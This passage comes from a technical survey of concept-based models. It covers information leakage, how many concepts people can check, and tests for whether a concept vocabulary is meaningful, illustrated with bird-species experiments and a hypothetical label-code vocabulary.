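where y is the class, c the true concept values and ĉ the predicted ones. H is the average remaining uncertainty about the class. The formula gives the amount by which the predicted values reduce this uncertainty for someone who already knows the true values. To estimate it, the researchers train one classifier on the true values alone and another on both kinds of values, then compare how much probability each gives to the correct class.

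Suppose there are eight equally common classes, giving three bits of uncertainty. A single true concept that splits them evenly leaves two bits, so the predicted value can leak at most two bits. Three true concepts that together identify the class leave no uncertainty, so the measured leakage must be zero. In general, leakage cannot exceed H(y | c), the uncertainty about the class that remains once the true concepts are known. With a small vocabulary, more of the decision can therefore depend on leaked information.

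The simulations fit this pattern. Makonnen and colleagues generated artificial data with five classes and controlled how much extra information the predicted values carried. Their leakage estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, which they attribute to the smaller vocabulary's limited capacity. The evidence is thin because the predicted values came from a formula rather than a trained model, and some estimates were negative, which true leakage cannot be. In a preliminary test with trained models, leakage fell as training put more weight on predicting the concepts correctly.

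*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. The value for one concept may reveal more than the first concept's true value would about either another concept or the class. Both forms are defined for one concept at a time, whereas the measure of Makonnen and colleagues covers the whole vocabulary. When concept representations are real-valued or high-dimensional, researchers can only estimate either form.

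### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete. A model that must recognize reptiles without a concept for scales can be accurate only if the missing information reaches the head some other way. On this view, leakage is "benign" if it supplies what the concepts leave out while each concept keeps a separate component that people can correct.

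The main experiment uses photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 concepts. One model predicts the species from the concepts, using a head trained on the concepts' true values. Another adds 500 unnamed activations that the network can use freely. During training, the second model must also predict the species after the experimenter replaces all its concept values with the true ones.

| | 22 concepts | 22 concepts and 500 free activations |
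|---|---|---|
| species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| concept detection (ROC-AUC; guessing gives 50%) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The leaky model is far more accurate and detects the concepts about equally well. Its accuracy also rises when people correct its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five entries with the largest weights in each model's head. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two versions of the first model share when they start from different random weights. Without the leaky model's extra training step, only 2.0 were the same. The usual tests of interpretability therefore give no reason to prefer the first model.

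The experiment shows that a model can sometimes be corrected despite leakage. A bird expert who wants accurate predictions and a way to give hints would reasonably choose the second model.

The comparison comes out differently for sound explanations. If the first model's concept values are yes or no, a sufficient set of them fixes its class for every image with those values. The second model's class also depends on 500 unnamed numbers, and the gap of nearly 26 percentage points indicates how much it relies on them. Because these numbers bypass the concepts, a guarantee that holds them fixed may in practice cover only one image.

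Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its vocabulary is incomplete. This is true if the explanation has to show why the bird belongs to its species. But a sufficient set explains why the classifier returned a class, and a model without leakage has a complete vocabulary for that purpose by construction. The first model misclassifies more than half the birds, and its explanations of those predictions are also sound.

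The overlap in weights is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the five largest entries each contribute 2 points to a species' score and the 500 free activations each contribute 0.03. The five then add 10 points and the others add 15, so most of the score comes from entries outside the top five.

Some of a leaky model's decisions can still have sound explanations. Suppose the head is linear and the named concepts put "sparrow" 6 points ahead of every other species. If each of the 500 free activations can reduce this lead by at most 0.01 points, together they can remove at most 5, so the named concepts are sufficient. If each can remove 0.02, together they can remove 10, and the named concepts are no longer sufficient. An explanation could then list "unnamed information" as an additional unit, so that readers would at least know which decisions depend on it.

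### How many concepts people can check

A vocabulary also has to be small enough for its users to check. If checking one concept in a photograph takes five seconds, the 7 melanoma concepts take 35 seconds, but the 312 bird concepts take 26 minutes, which few people would spend on one bird.

Skirzyński and colleagues include this work in their measure of how much a model saves. The model classifies the cases in which its confidence is high and leaves the rest to people, who may check some concepts so that the model can classify more cases. The work saved is the share of cases the model classifies, minus the average share of concepts that people check per case. For example, checks that raise the share of classified cases from 20% to 40% are worthwhile only if people check less than a fifth of the vocabulary on average, which is about five of the 27 Sudoku concepts per board.

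By default, each check counts for 1/m, where m is the number of concepts, so adding concepts that nobody needs to check makes checks of the others count for less. One check counts for 14% of a case with 7 concepts and 0.3% of a case with 312, although it takes the same time. Skirzyński and colleagues allow other weights for each check, and weighting checks by the seconds they take would avoid the problem.

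People also cannot check every concept that a machine can detect. Skirzyński and colleagues generate pictures of robots whose type depends on their body parts. At some resolutions, a network can recognize the shape of the mouth but people cannot. The foot can be described by one concept, flat or pointed, or by ten concepts, one for each subtype. Using ten concepts gives people more to check, even if the robot's type depends only on whether the foot is flat or pointed.

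In the label code, even one check takes a lot of work, because a person has to identify a bird's species to verify the fourth digit of its class number, and identifying the species was the whole task.

### Tests for meaning

The label code is useful for testing methods meant to separate meaningful vocabularies from empty ones. The table covers both the version that presents the digits as digits of the class number and the version that calls them "feathers", "beak" and so on.

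| Test | Digits presented as digits | Digits under borrowed names |
|---|---|---|
| agreement with human labels | passes if the classifier is accurate | fails |
| correcting concept values | passes | fails |
| measured leakage | none | some, unless the true concepts determine the class |
| linear g on the last layer | passes with two classes | passes with two classes |
| inputs from new classes | fails | fails |
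| description length, including g | fails | fails |

To test agreement, we compare g's output with labels that people gave to the same images. The borrowed names fail this test, since the digit called "feathers" will be "no" for many birds. The open version passes, because people who know the species can write down its ten digits, and an accurate classifier will usually agree with them.

Correcting values gives the same result. If we replace the ten digits with those of the true class, the head returns the correct class every time, which is better than any real concept model is likely to do. If we instead replace only the digit called "feathers" with the true value for feathers, the head decodes the wrong number. A model can also learn to pass this test without any training on concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network to predict the right species after an experimenter overwrote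 chosen neurons with true concept values. Correcting those neurons improved its predictions, and their own activations came to match the concepts fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 80.8%.

The leakage measure does not detect the open version because the true digits already determine the class, so H(y | c) is zero. It can fail to detect the borrowed names for the same reason. If the true values of the real concepts identify the species, the false values add no further information about it. A leakage score of zero therefore has to be accompanied by a check of agreement.

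The effect of limiting the complexity of g depends on g's input. If g takes the last layer as input, even a very simple g can read off the answer. If g takes the pixels as input, a strict limit excludes the label code, because computing it requires running the whole classifier. But the same limit would probably exclude "feathers", which also takes a large network to detect.

Testing on new classes exposes both versions. For a species outside the original list, "feathers" still has a correct value that a person can check, while the label code can only return the number of a listed species. This is another form of Geiger and colleagues' arrow test, and it requires people to decide which new inputs the concept should cover.

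Description length counts the information needed to state everything the reader does not already have, including the vocabulary. Defining the ten digits requires describing the classifier, which takes 16 million bits for a network with a million 16-bit weights, while the explanation itself takes ten bits. The word "feathers" takes about 17 bits if it comes from a list of 100,000 words. The feather detector's output will sometimes differ from people's judgments, so the description also has to list those exceptions, which takes about 16,000 bits if there are 1,000 among 50,000 images. Even ten such concepts would take only about a hundredth as many bits as the digits.

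Sutter and colleagues mention description length among earlier attempts to solve a similar problem with probes, which are small models that predict a variable from a network's activations. That debate ended without agreement on how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity. For concepts, the description length depends on which words can be specified by pointing to a dictionary entry. "Sparrow" is in the dictionary, as are "feathers" and "beak", so a vocabulary with one concept per class needs no more description per concept than one built from parts, and it gives shorter explanations.

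Canizales and colleagues removed words too similar to the class names, which prevents explanations that only repeat the class name, but someone has to decide how similar is too similar. "Songbird" is less specific than "sparrow". "Small brown bird with a short, thick beak" is nearly as specific as "sparrow", but a reader can check that description against the photograph.
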